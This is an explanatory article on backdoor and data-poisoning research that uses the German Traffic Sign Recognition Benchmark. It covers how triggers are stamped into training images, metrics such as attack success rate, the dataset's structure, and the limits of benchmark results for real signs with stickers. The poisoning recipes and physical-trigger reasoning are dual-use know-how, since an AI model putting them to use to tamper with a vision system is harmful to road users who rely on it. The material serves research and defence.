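# The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark in Backdoor Research, and How Far Its Results Apply to Real Signs

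## What is a backdoor attack, and how is one tested on sign images?

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public collection of about 51,840 small cropped photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. It comes from a 2011 machine-learning competition, and security researchers later adopted it as one of their default datasets for studying backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, and it leaves the network's answers on normal inputs unchanged. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a network that reads signs correctly, except that it mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Most later work on road signs repeats this example.

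*CIS-BA* (2025) notes that most backdoor research on image classification uses digital triggers. Researchers add these to image files with software. Such experiments don't establish whether a sticker on a real sign, filmed from a moving car, would also work as a trigger.

A backdoor can be pictured as two networks that receive the same image. One classifies the sign, the other detects the trigger, and a final step overrides the first network's answer whenever the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot deliver this arrangement because the customer has already fixed the network's architecture. The attacker therefore needs weights (the numbers a network acquires in training) that make a single ordinary network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found such weights by tampering with the training data, which is known as poisoning.

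Poisoning is a broader term than backdoor. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses it for any attack at the training stage, including attacks that ruin the model. Checking the model's accuracy tends to reveal those attacks, but a backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves the accuracy unchanged.

### Planting the backdoor

The attacker first picks a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target class, such as one of the speed limits. The attacker then selects a small share of the training images, usually at random, adds the square to each, and changes each label to the target class. A stop sign with a yellow square is now labeled as a speed limit. Someone then trains the network on the whole set in the usual way. This can be the victim, who doesn't know about the square.

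Training adjusts the weights θ so as to make the network's total error small. With n clean images and m poisoned ones, the total has two parts:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(x′ⱼ), y_target)

Here f is the network, and L measures how far its prediction is from the label. The first sum covers the clean images with their true labels, and the second covers the poisoned images, which all carry the target label. Training treats both sums alike. It can usually make both small for a network of normal size, because the clean images teach the network to read ordinary signs and the trigger reliably indicates the target label in the poisoned images.

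This is the dirty-label version, in which the attacker changes labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines both this and a clean-label version, in which the poisoned images keep their true labels. The clean-label version suits an attacker who can submit images but cannot control how they are labeled. It is also harder to carry out, because the network no longer learns the wrong association directly from the labels. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of trigger designs, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) describe dirty-label poisoning as more popular in existing work.

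A trigger that someone adds by editing the pixels of an image file is a stamped trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, write the edit as a formula, which in shortened notation reads:

x′ = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ t

x is the original image, t is the trigger image, and x′ is the poisoned image. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two arrays position by position. The array α holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour channel, which sets how much of the trigger shows through there.

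For an opaque patch, α is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, so the trigger completely replaces the picture inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues used a patch of 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of everyday things. Such a patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, a little under 1%.

A faint blend uses a small α, such as 0.1, across the whole image. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the trigger image has 50 at the same position, the blend gives 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, a change that a person looking through the files could easily miss. An opaque patch would change the same pixel to 50.

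Some stamped triggers do not fit the formula with a single fixed t. Abad and colleagues tested two of them: WaNet, which warps the image slightly and smoothly, and SSBA, which computes a different faint disturbance for each image. Both still work by editing image files.

### Measuring the result

Testing a backdoor attack requires three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, usually from outside the attacker's chosen class, that the model assigns to that class. An attacker wants a low poisoning rate, normal clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

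Suppose an experimenter uses the usual GTSRB split of 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. They set the poisoning rate at 1%, which means stamping and relabelling 392 training images, and train a network on the resulting set. If the network then classifies 12,380 of the untouched test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 98.0%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports 98.11% for one common type of network trained on GTSRB without any attack, so the experimenter's network would pass an ordinary accuracy check.

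Suppose the target class has 450 of the 12,630 test images. The experimenter sets those aside and stamps the trigger on the remaining 12,180. If the network assigns 11,900 of these to the target class, the attack success rate is 11,900 / 12,180, or 97.7%. The attack failed on the other 280, though the network may have misclassified some of them as a third kind of sign. Wu and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of triggered images that still receive their true label, which they call robust accuracy.

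The 450 images are excluded because they already show the target speed-limit sign, so classifying them as that sign is no evidence of a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, instead gives a formula that uses the whole test set. In the example, including the 450 images would raise the rate only from 97.7% to 97.8% if the network classified them all as the target class. Including them matters more when an attack fails or there are few classes. A network that classified every sign correctly and ignored the trigger would still score 3.6% if they were included.

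In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used photographs of ten people and reported an attack success rate of about 10% for models without a backdoor. That is roughly the rate to expect if the target person's own pictures were included in the count.

Papers also calculate poisoning rates differently. Abad and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images, m, by the size of the original training set, n. Wenger and colleagues divide m by the total number of clean and poisoned images, n + m. The two methods give nearly the same result at 1%. Wenger and colleagues used a rate of 25% for their main comparison, or one poisoned image for every three clean ones, which is 33% by the first method.

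Poisoning rates vary widely. Abad and colleagues list earlier papers with rates from 0.5% to 50%, while Wu and colleagues tested 0.1% to 10%. A higher rate generally strengthens the backdoor, but it can reduce clean accuracy and requires the attacker to poison more of the training data. Very low rates can be enough in some settings. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) reached an attack success rate above 90% on face recognition with about 50 poisoned images alongside about 600,000 clean ones.

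### Getting the trigger in, and showing it later

To interpret an attack success rate, readers also need to know how the attacker got the trigger into the training data or the model, and how the attacker presents it once the model is in use. Papers often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing image files and slipping them into a dataset that others will use, which is plausible where a company relies on outside contributors. The attacker can also use a real object as the trigger and contribute photographs that include it, as Wenger and colleagues did with sunglasses, bandanas, stickers and other everyday items. A third method is to supply a finished model. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, and one who downloads a ready-made network and adapts it. In both cases, the supplier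 controls the whole training process and can tune the trigger and the weights together.

At test time, the attacker can edit the image on its way to the model, adding the same sort of stamped trigger as before. The attacker can also place a physical trigger (a real object, mark or light) in the scene, so that the camera photographs it together with the sign.

An attacker can use a digital or a physical trigger in training, and either kind at test time. The standard benchmark experiment, as in BackdoorBench, edits image files at both stages. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an attack that inserts views of a real mug into training images, at many positions and sizes, so that an actual mug is meant to set off the backdoor later. Wenger and colleagues tried the same mixture on faces. They used software to paste sunglasses and bandanas into the training pictures, then tested on people wearing real ones,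 which worked about as well as the pasted ones. Whether an attack is purely digital therefore depends on the trigger used at test time, not on whether the training images were edited.

On a road, the attacker can normally add the trigger at test time only by physically changing the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, which anyone can reach in public. The car's camera captures the image and its software processes it moments later, so editing the pixels would require breaking into a particular vehicle's system while it drives. Wenger and colleagues call this kind of access a rather strong assumption. Someone who had it would hardly need a backdoor, since they could presumably overwrite the sign reading directly.

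This rules out some triggers that work well on image files. For example, a faint pattern blended over the whole image has no obvious physical equivalent, because it would also have to cover the background behind the sign. Poisoning the training data is much less constrained, because an attacker can edit the image files on a computer months before any car passes the sign.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

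Research on adversarial examples also uses stickers on road signs, so these attacks are easy to confuse with backdoor attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. The attacker does not need to tamper with training and, as *NCCR* (2025) notes, does not change the model's parameters. NIST classifies these attacks separately, as evasion.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an early attack on signs in which Eykholt and colleagues computed patterns that would mislead a sign classifier, printed them as black-and-white stickers and put them on real traffic signs. Those patterns had to exploit weaknesses the model already had. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can choose almost any trigger, even a yellow sticky note, because the model learns to respond to it during training. However, the attacker needs access to the training data or the model.

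An adversarial sticker that works on a real sign is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor trigger would too. The two attacks also need different defenses. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are partly meant to treat inputs with a particular property differently.

### What kind of machine is under attack

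It also matters which part of the car's software an experiment covers. A sign classifier names the sign in an image already cropped to that sign. A sign detector finds signs in a full camera frame and names them. A sign recognition system is everything in the car that turns camera frames into a sign the car displays or acts on, including detection, tracking from frame to frame, and memory.

An attacker wants a classifier to give a sign the wrong name, but may instead want a detector to miss the sign altogether. Abbasi and colleagues therefore define the attack success rate for detectors more broadly, to include any misbehaviour the attacker intended, such as a missed object. GTSRB images are cropped to a single sign, so an attack success rate on the benchmark measures success against a sign classifier.

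## What does the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contain?

The cropped images come from about 10 hours of video that a research team recorded by day while driving on different types of road in Germany in March, October and November 2010. The camera took 25 frames a second at 1360 × 1024 pixels and set its exposure automatically. *Man vs. Computer*, the 2012 account of the dataset by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, uses "track" to mean the series of images of one physical sign taken as the car passes it. The dataset has only one track for each physical sign, so no sign appears again on another day or in different weather.

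Annotators marked and labelled the signs in the full camera frames, which produced 144,769 images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes. (*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, the 2011 paper by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues on the first stage of the competition, gives about 133,000 images for the same signs.) The team then discarded every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than 9 tracks. From each track with more than 30 images, they kept 30 at equal intervals.

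This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. At 30 images per sign, that is 1,728 signs, which fits the "more than 1,700" in the 2012 paper. The rules removed 27 classes, 688 signs and almost two thirds of the images.

The limit of 30 images corrects for the speed of the car. Tracks originally ran from about 5 to 250 images, depending mostly on how fast the car passed the sign. Consecutive images of a slowly passed sign are almost identical, so keeping them all would have filled the dataset with near-copies of stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits, which cars pass slowly. The team still wanted several images per sign because a sign's appearance changes a lot over a track. The sign is only a few pixels wide from far away and tends to blur close up, and the light and background can change on the way.

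The 30-image minimum excludes signs that the annotators could follow for less than 1.2 seconds, which is how long 30 consecutive frames last at 25 frames a second. A sign that a parked van hides until the last moment would probably be excluded.

### What a single image looks like

The signs range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels, and small ones are much more common than large ones. The team left a margin of 10%, with a minimum of 5 pixels, around each sign so that edge-detection methods could find its outline.

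When a sign is small, the 5-pixel minimum margin takes up much of the image. A sample record on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, describes a 31 × 31 pixel image in which the sign is only about 20 pixels across, so the sign fills less than half of the image. A small trigger stamped into the corner would land on the background, where a sticker on the sign could not be.

Each image comes with the coordinates of a box around the sign, so users can crop out the margin, as the team that won the competition did. The sign is not always in the middle of the image, because some signs were close to the edge of the camera frame, according to the dataset page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute that published the benchmark. The images differ in size and shape. Most neural networks need inputs of one fixed size, so users rescale the images, often to 32 × 32 pixels in backdoor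 papers.

The classes vary widely in size. Speed limit signs make up a third of the dataset. The average class has about 1,200 images, but a class needed only nine signs, or 270 images, to be included. About three quarters of those, or roughly 200, would be in the training set.

This affects backdoor experiments. If the target class has only 200 genuine training images, the 392 poisoned images in the earlier 1% example outnumber them almost two to one. A clean-label attacker, who can only alter images that already belong to the target class, could poison only about 0.5% of the training set, even by altering every image in that class.

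### How the images are divided

The team split the dataset at random into parts of about 50%, 25% and 25%, keeping the class proportions the same in each. They kept all the images of each individual sign in the same part. These images are so similar that the parts would otherwise not be independent, and a classifier could score well on the test images by remembering particular signs.

The first stage of the competition took place online in January 2011. Teams trained on the 50% part, and the organisers tested them on one of the smaller parts. For the final, the organisers merged those two parts for training and tested on the quarter they had held back. This is the usual split today. The 12,630 test images come from 421 signs. The 39,209 training images come from 1,307 signs, with one image missing, which is why *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026)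 lists 51,839 images in the dataset instead of 51,840.

The training set keeps each track together and in order. The organisers shuffled the test set and removed the track information, so that nobody could work out the class of a difficult image from easier images of the same sign.

Some copies of the dataset have a smaller training set. One version on Hugging Face has 26,640 training images, which is 888 tracks of 30 and matches the 50% part from the first stage. The GTSRB loader in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, downloads a training file called "GTSRB-Training_fixed.zip", which also appears to be the first-stage set. A poisoning rate of 1% means 266 poisoned images in the smaller set and 392 in the larger one. Two papers can therefore report the same dataset and poisoning rate even though their models were trained on different amounts of clean and poisoned data.

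### The 2011 competition

More than 20 teams took part in the online stage. Some uploaded so many slightly different entries that they were in effect tuning their programs to the test images, so the organisers limited each team to ten entries. According to the competition's news page, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, teams at the final on 2 August 2011 received new test images on the spot, had about 80 minutes to run their classifiers, and could submit only one result.

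A committee of neural networks won the competition with 99.46% of the images correct. Each network took the sign scaled to 48 × 48 pixels as input, and the committee combined their answers. A single neural network from another team reached 98.31%, and a random forest, which takes a majority vote over many decision trees, reached 96.14%. The organisers' baseline, a simple linear classifier that used a summary of the edge directions in each image, reached 95.68%.

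The organisers measured human performance on the same test images in two ways. To find the average, they split the images randomly among 32 people, about 400 each. For each image, participants saw the original, an enlarged copy and an enlarged copy with more contrast, then clicked on the sign class they thought matched. They classified 98.84% of the images correctly.

Some testers may have been given harder images than others, so the organisers also looked for one good tester. Eight people classified the same 500 images from outside the test set, and the best of them then classified all 12,630 test images over several sessions, scoring 99.22%.

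Neither test resembles driving. The testers saw cropped images of signs, without the surrounding street to help them, and the images were often dark or blurred in ways that people rarely experience on a road. In the first stage, the program also moved to the next image at the first click, and some testers reported that accidental double-clicks had lowered their scores.

| Type of sign | Network committee | Best human | Average human | Linear baseline |
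|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 99.46% | 99.22% | 98.84% | 95.68% |
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 97.63% | 95.37% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.93% | 96.80% |
| Ends of restrictions | 99.72% | 98.89% | 98.89% | 85.83% |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89% | 100.00% | 99.72% | 97.18% |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.67% | 93.73% |
| Signs with a unique shape | 99.22% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.63% |

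The committee's lead over the best human is small, about 30 images out of 12,630, which is the number in a single track. Stallkamp and colleagues found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats every image as independent evidence, and images of the same sign tend to be misclassified together. One diamond-shaped priority sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The camera had overexposed about half the images in that track, so the sign's yellow centre was mostly lost. A slightly different selection of signs could have put the best human ahead. The committee's lead over the average tester, almost 80 images, is more convincing.

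People and programs made errors on different images. More than 70% of the best human's errors were on speed limits, mainly because single digits are hard to tell apart at low resolution. Most of the rest were on triangular danger signs, where a few dark pixels distinguish a bend in the road from a deer. Most of the programs also confused signs within these two groups, getting the general shape right but the number or icon wrong. The linear baseline also tended to classify any round sign as a speed limit, because speed limits were so common in the training data.

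Both humans and programs did worst on the smallest images. The best human made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels, and the average group made none above 75. But the programs got worse again on the largest images, possibly because signs close to a moving car are often blurred or appear twice.

Stickers also caused errors. Stallkamp and colleagues report that in the first stage, the programs' mistakes on blue mandatory signs were mostly on roundabout signs and on the signs that tell drivers to pass an obstacle on the left or right. The pass-left and pass-right signs usually stand close to the ground, within people's reach, and stickers or spray paint often make them harder to read. People still classified 99.72% of the mandatory signs correctly, against 97.89% for the winning program of that stage. GTSRB therefore contains some correctly labeled photos of real signs with stickers on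 them, so a network trained on the clean dataset gets at least a little training in ignoring such marks.

### What near-perfect accuracy means for later use

The 2011 winners made about 68 errors. The best result on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard for the competition, which stopped taking entries in July 2020, is 99.71%, or about 37 errors. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.9% for a more recent network, or about 13 errors. That is about 55 fewer than in 2011, a difference of fewer than two tracks of images.

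Differences of this size are a poor basis for ranking classifiers. The organisers published the labels of the final test set in August 2011, so anyone can now adjust a program until it gets a few more test images right, as some teams did in the online stage. Some of the remaining images may also be impossible to classify correctly. Two of the committee's errors came from badly placed boxes around the sign.

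The high accuracy is useful for backdoor research because a network without a backdoor makes so few mistakes that any loss of clean accuracy is easy to spot. A loss of one percentage point adds 126 errors, which would roughly triple the error count of a network as good as the 2011 committee. On a harder dataset, the same loss could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

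A score of 99.9% on GTSRB does not prove that a network can read German signs in general. Sielemann and colleagues tested a network with that score on computer-generated images of the same 43 classes, varying the dirt, wear, shadows, lighting and camera angle. It got 89.4% of these right with one rendering method and 87.4% with another. Some of that drop may be due to the artificial look of the images. But networks trained only on the artificial images got about 98% right on GTSRB, so the two kinds of image cannot be very different. A more likely reason is that GTSRB covers a narrower range of conditions than the generated images.

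Zhao and colleagues, whose own collection has 454 classes from many countries, consider GTSRB to have many images but few kinds of sign. They warn that high accuracy on benchmarks does not necessarily carry over to real driving. Clean accuracy on GTSRB is best read as a check that a backdoored network still works as well as an ordinary one on this set of images.

### What tracks mean for poisoning

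Backdoor papers report how many images are poisoned, but someone attacking with stickers needs to know how many physical signs to alter. These two numbers differ greatly in GTSRB. The figures below are calculated from the size of the dataset, not measured in an experiment.

Suppose an attacker again poisons 392 training images, or 1%, and picks them at random. Any one image has a 99% chance of escaping. All 30 images of a given sign escape with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The attacker therefore touches about 26% of the signs:

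1,307 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 340 signs

About 293 of these have a single poisoned image, about 43 have two, and only four or so have more.

If someone puts real stickers on signs before the camera car passes, the stickers appear in every frame. Each sign then supplies 30 poisoned images, so 13 signs supply 390, and the poisoning rate is again 1%.

| | 392 images at random | Real stickers |
|---|---|---|
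| Poisoned images | 392 | 390 |
| Signs affected | about 340 | 13 |
| Poisoned images per affected sign | usually 1 | 30 |
| Clean images of the same signs | usually 29 | 0 |

The network gets quite different training data in these two cases. With random stamping, it sees many pairs of nearly identical pictures. One frame of a stop sign has a yellow square and a speed limit label, while the next has no square and the label "stop". Almost nothing else differs, so the network should easily learn to connect the square with the wrong label. The square also appears on hundreds of different signs, so the network is unlikely to associate it with any particular background.

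With real stickers on 13 signs, there are no clean frames of the same signs, so the network could partly learn to recognise those signs and their surroundings instead of the sticker. But it would also see the sticker at many sizes, angles and levels of blur, as it would on the road. A stamp that always covers the same pixels does not provide this variation. It is hard to say in advance which effect would matter more, so an attack success rate for random stamping at 1% is weak evidence about stickers on 1% of the signs.

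An attacker who puts stickers on real signs also has to deal with the labels, because an annotator who sees a stop sign with a yellow square on it will still label it as a stop sign. Unless the attacker can also change the labels, the stickers only allow a clean-label attack, and the attacker would have to put them on signs of the target class.

Tracks also cause problems when researchers split the training set again to get validation images, which they often need, for example to decide when to stop training. The easy way is to set aside a random 20% of the training images. The chance that all 30 images of a sign stay in the training portion is then 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, so all but one or two of the 1,307 signs end up in both portions. Most validation images then show signs that also appear in the training images, photographed from slightly nearer or further away, and the measured accuracy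 is too high. Stallkamp and colleagues raised the same concern about an earlier collection of some 36,000 Spanish sign images, whose random split accounted only for class proportions.

In a backdoor experiment, the leak means that the network may also have trained on images of a validation sign with the trigger on it. If the attacker has poisoned 1% of the remaining training images, this is true for about one validation image in five.

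Researchers can avoid this by setting aside whole tracks. The training images are already grouped by track, and the 25% part from the online stage, with about 419 signs, can serve as a validation set. The official test set is also free of the leak, but it lacks track information. In the earlier example, an attack succeeds on 11,900 of 12,180 triggered test images. Without track information, researchers can't tell whether the 280 failures are scattered over more than 200 signs or are nearly all the images of nine or ten signs on which the trigger never works.

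## Why did backdoor researchers adopt it as a default dataset?

Road signs became a standard example in backdoor research through a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, which attacked a sign detector using American signs in full camera frames. From 2018 onwards, many researchers switched to GTSRB's cropped images of German signs and attacked a sign classifier instead.

Experiments were much simpler with a classifier than with a detector. A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attack on that image either works or fails, while a detector can go wrong in several ways.

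Liao, Zhong and colleagues switched to GTSRB early. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018), they ran their main experiments on it and used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only to check that the results held for other images. They had driving in mind, and in their opening example an attacker makes an unmanned vehicle read a left-turn sign as a right-turn sign.

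Two well-known defences from 2019, Neural Cleanse and ABS, probably did more to establish the dataset. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested its own defence on GTSRB with the same network design that Neural Cleanse had used.

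*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) looks for weaknesses in Neural Cleanse, ABS and a third defence. It uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB because the inventors of those defences had used them. Reusing them is sensible, since a defence that fails on unfamiliar data may only need adjusting. But it also means the datasets in an influential paper tend to reappear in the papers that test its claims.

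Researchers soon began using GTSRB because earlier backdoor papers had used it. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave every image its own trigger and tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They write that they followed previous backdoor papers, and that using the same datasets makes their results more comparable. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, from the same year, also includes GTSRB. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) calls the dataset widely used, and *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) cites five earlier papers for a similar description.

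### The reasons researchers give

Tang and colleagues preferred GTSRB for their basic experiments because it is small enough for others to reproduce the work, but has more varied images than MNIST and more classes than CIFAR-10.

One of their experiments needed both qualities. It tested how many classes an attacker must take poisoned images from to create a backdoor that works on every class. They kept one target class and varied the number of source classes from one to ten. CIFAR-10 has only nine classes besides the target, too few for this experiment. They also tested ten combinations of source classes and poisoned images five times each, which meant training about 50 networks for a single table.

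Signs also suited their defence, which assumes that conditions such as lighting and angle vary in the same way in every class. They give traffic signs and faces as examples of where this holds. For GTSRB it can only be roughly true, since some kinds of sign have more stickers on them than others.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) chose GTSRB partly for its direct practical use. They argue that, unlike MNIST and CIFAR-10, it consists of pictures of physical signs for a real-world task.

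That is a good reason to care about signs, but their attack has little to do with signs on real roads. One of their triggers is the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, hidden in the lowest binary digits of the pixel values. The text takes up 4,000 bits, but a 32 × 32 colour image has only 3,072 brightness values, so the method fills the lowest digit of every value and then moves on to the next digit. No value changes by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody could put such a trigger on a metal sign, and the same is true of the faint whole-image patterns that Liao and colleagues used.

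*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) gives variety as the reason. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size and its images all have the same dimensions, whereas GTSRB has classes of unequal size and images of up to 250 × 250 pixels. Unequal class sizes affect a poisoning experiment, as the example of a target class with only 200 training images showed. The variety in image size matters less because most researchers resize all the images before training.

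Having many classes also makes it harder to test an attack on every pair of source and target classes. Li, Xue and colleagues tested one of their attacks on all 90 pairs in MNIST and all 90 in CIFAR-10, but on only three of the 1,806 pairs in GTSRB.

### Convenience and CIFAR-10

Convenience probably matters at least as much as any of these reasons, although researchers seldom mention it. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from how they set up their experiments.

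CIFAR-10 is the dataset most often used alongside GTSRB, and researchers can reuse almost everything they have built for it. Nguyen and Tran chose a network that a public code collection recommended for CIFAR-10, and trained the same type of network on GTSRB. They also used the same design on both datasets for the second network, which generates the triggers. The classifier took almost the same time to run on both datasets. Apart from the number of classes, the main difference they describe is that they left out mirror images when training on signs.

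Training also takes little computing power. At 32 × 32 pixels, the 39,209 training images take up about 120 megabytes uncompressed, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, has 49 times as many pixels. Li, Xue and colleagues ran their experiments on one machine with a GTX 1080, a graphics card made for computer games.

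The savings add up because backdoor experiments need many networks. For a fair test, researchers have to train a new network for each trigger, poisoning rate and target class, and preferably several to allow for chance. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made ten backdoored networks for each attack in each setting, or 80 per setting across eight attacks.

The number of classes is also convenient. Neural Cleanse compares each class with the others, and 43 classes give a better idea of what is normal than CIFAR-10's ten. Its search runs once per class, so it takes longer than on CIFAR-10 but far less time than on a dataset with hundreds of classes.

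Finally, a researcher with a new attack has to compare it with older ones. On a new dataset, the researcher has to run all the older attacks again, and reviewers may suspect the researcher of tuning them less carefully than the new attack. Using GTSRB avoids much of this work because older attacks already have published results on it. This advantage grows with each paper that uses GTSRB, even if a better collection of signs becomes available.

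### Shared toolkits

Using the same dataset is not enough to make results comparable. Li, Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common type of network, on GTSRB, and it classified 95.31% of their validation images correctly before they added a backdoor. Pang and colleagues reached 98.18% with a ResNet-18. The difference of almost three percentage points is unrelated to backdoors, yet it is larger than the loss of accuracy on clean images that most attackers would accept. The two teams must have prepared the images or trained the networks differently.

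Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo, a collection of open-source programs for running attacks and defences under the same conditions. They point out that the inventors of two earlier attacks had used different triggers, datasets and networks, so their published results could not be compared directly. TrojanZoo contains eight attacks and 14 defences. Its five main datasets are GTSRB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), ten classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet, and faces of 20 people from VGGFace2. It uses the GTSRB images at 32 × 32 pixels.

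BackdoorBench has a similar purpose. Wu and colleagues complain that researchers compare new methods with too few others, on too few networks and datasets. The first version had eight attacks and nine defences, and the 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences. The benchmark's four datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The team also publishes a leaderboard and the trained networks, so a newcomer can start from existing results.

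These toolkits make careful work easier but changing datasets harder. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence, or almost 2,900 per dataset on average. Anyone who wanted to add a more realistic collection of signs would have to run a similar number to cover it as thoroughly. Even with small images, the team could not run all 51,200 combinations of their attacks, defences, networks, datasets and five poisoning rates.

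### How researchers prepare the images

Researchers resize the images, usually to 32 × 32 pixels, and alter them slightly at random during training so that the network learns to handle small differences. Nguyen and Tran used random crops, which shift the sign a little within the image, and random rotations. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) uses only random crops. Neither applies these random changes to the test images.

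Random mirroring is common for CIFAR-10, because a mirrored cat still looks like a cat, but it is a bad idea for road signs. A mirrored "keep right" sign looks like a "keep left" sign but still has its old label, and a mirrored speed limit sign shows a number that no real sign would. *Marksman Backdoor* describes its changes to the GTSRB images as similar to those for CIFAR-10, which included mirroring. If the researchers also mirrored the signs, they trained the network on some wrongly labelled images.

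Resizing images to 32 × 32 pixels removes a lot of information from the larger ones. A 250 × 250 image has 62,500 pixels, while its resized copy has 1,024, or 1.6% as many. The smallest images are only about 25 pixels wide, and enlarging them adds pixels but no detail. Images that are not square also become slightly stretched or squashed.

The original size of an image roughly indicates how far away the sign was. After resizing, near and distant signs fill about the same space and differ only in sharpness. If the experimenter adds the trigger after resizing, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels is equally sharp on a sign that was close to the car and on one that was barely visible. Scaled back to the original images, the same patch would be about 23 pixels wide in the largest and just over 2 in the smallest.

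Some researchers use other sizes. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) uses sign images of 48 × 48 pixels, as the winners of the 2011 competition did. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels covers about 0.4% of a 48 × 48 image and 0.9% of a 32 × 32 one, so trigger sizes in pixels are not comparable between papers with different image sizes.

Liao and colleagues made five extra copies of every training image by rotating, scaling or shifting it, which gave them 235,254 images. To simulate an attacker who has not seen the training data, they trained the network on most of these images and gave the attacker the rest.

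The attacker in this test may have known more than the team intended. There are six versions of each photograph and usually 30 photographs of each sign, so the same sign can appear in 180 images. Unless the team kept all the images of each sign together, nearly every sign in the attacker's part of the data also appeared in the training data. The same leak occurs when researchers split off validation images at random.

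Descriptions of the dataset have become less reliable as prepared copies have spread. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) lists every GTSRB image as 32 × 32 pixels, and *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* lists them as 48 × 48. Both describe a resized copy as if it were the original. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* puts the total at 60,000 images, although its training and test counts add up to 51,839.

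Nguyen and Tran list 39,252 training images in one table and 39,209 in their supplement. The difference is 43, the number of classes. Each class folder in the training set contains one annotation file, so the larger figure may include those files. Such mistakes hardly affect the results, but they suggest that some researchers load GTSRB without looking closely at where the pictures came from.

### How common it is now

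No known survey counts how many backdoor papers use GTSRB, but individual papers show that it remained in regular use through 2025. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (February 2025) compares a new defence with nine others on three datasets, including GTSRB. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (December 2025) uses the same three datasets to test backdoor detection methods.

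| Work | Year | Main datasets besides GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 2018 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2019 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MegaFace (faces) |
| Li, Xue and colleagues | 2019 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
| Nguyen and Tran | 2020 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Pang and colleagues | 2020 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet (10 classes), VGGFace2 |
| *Marksman Backdoor* | 2022 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
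| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
| *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* | 2024 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet (10 classes) |
| *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* | 2025 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
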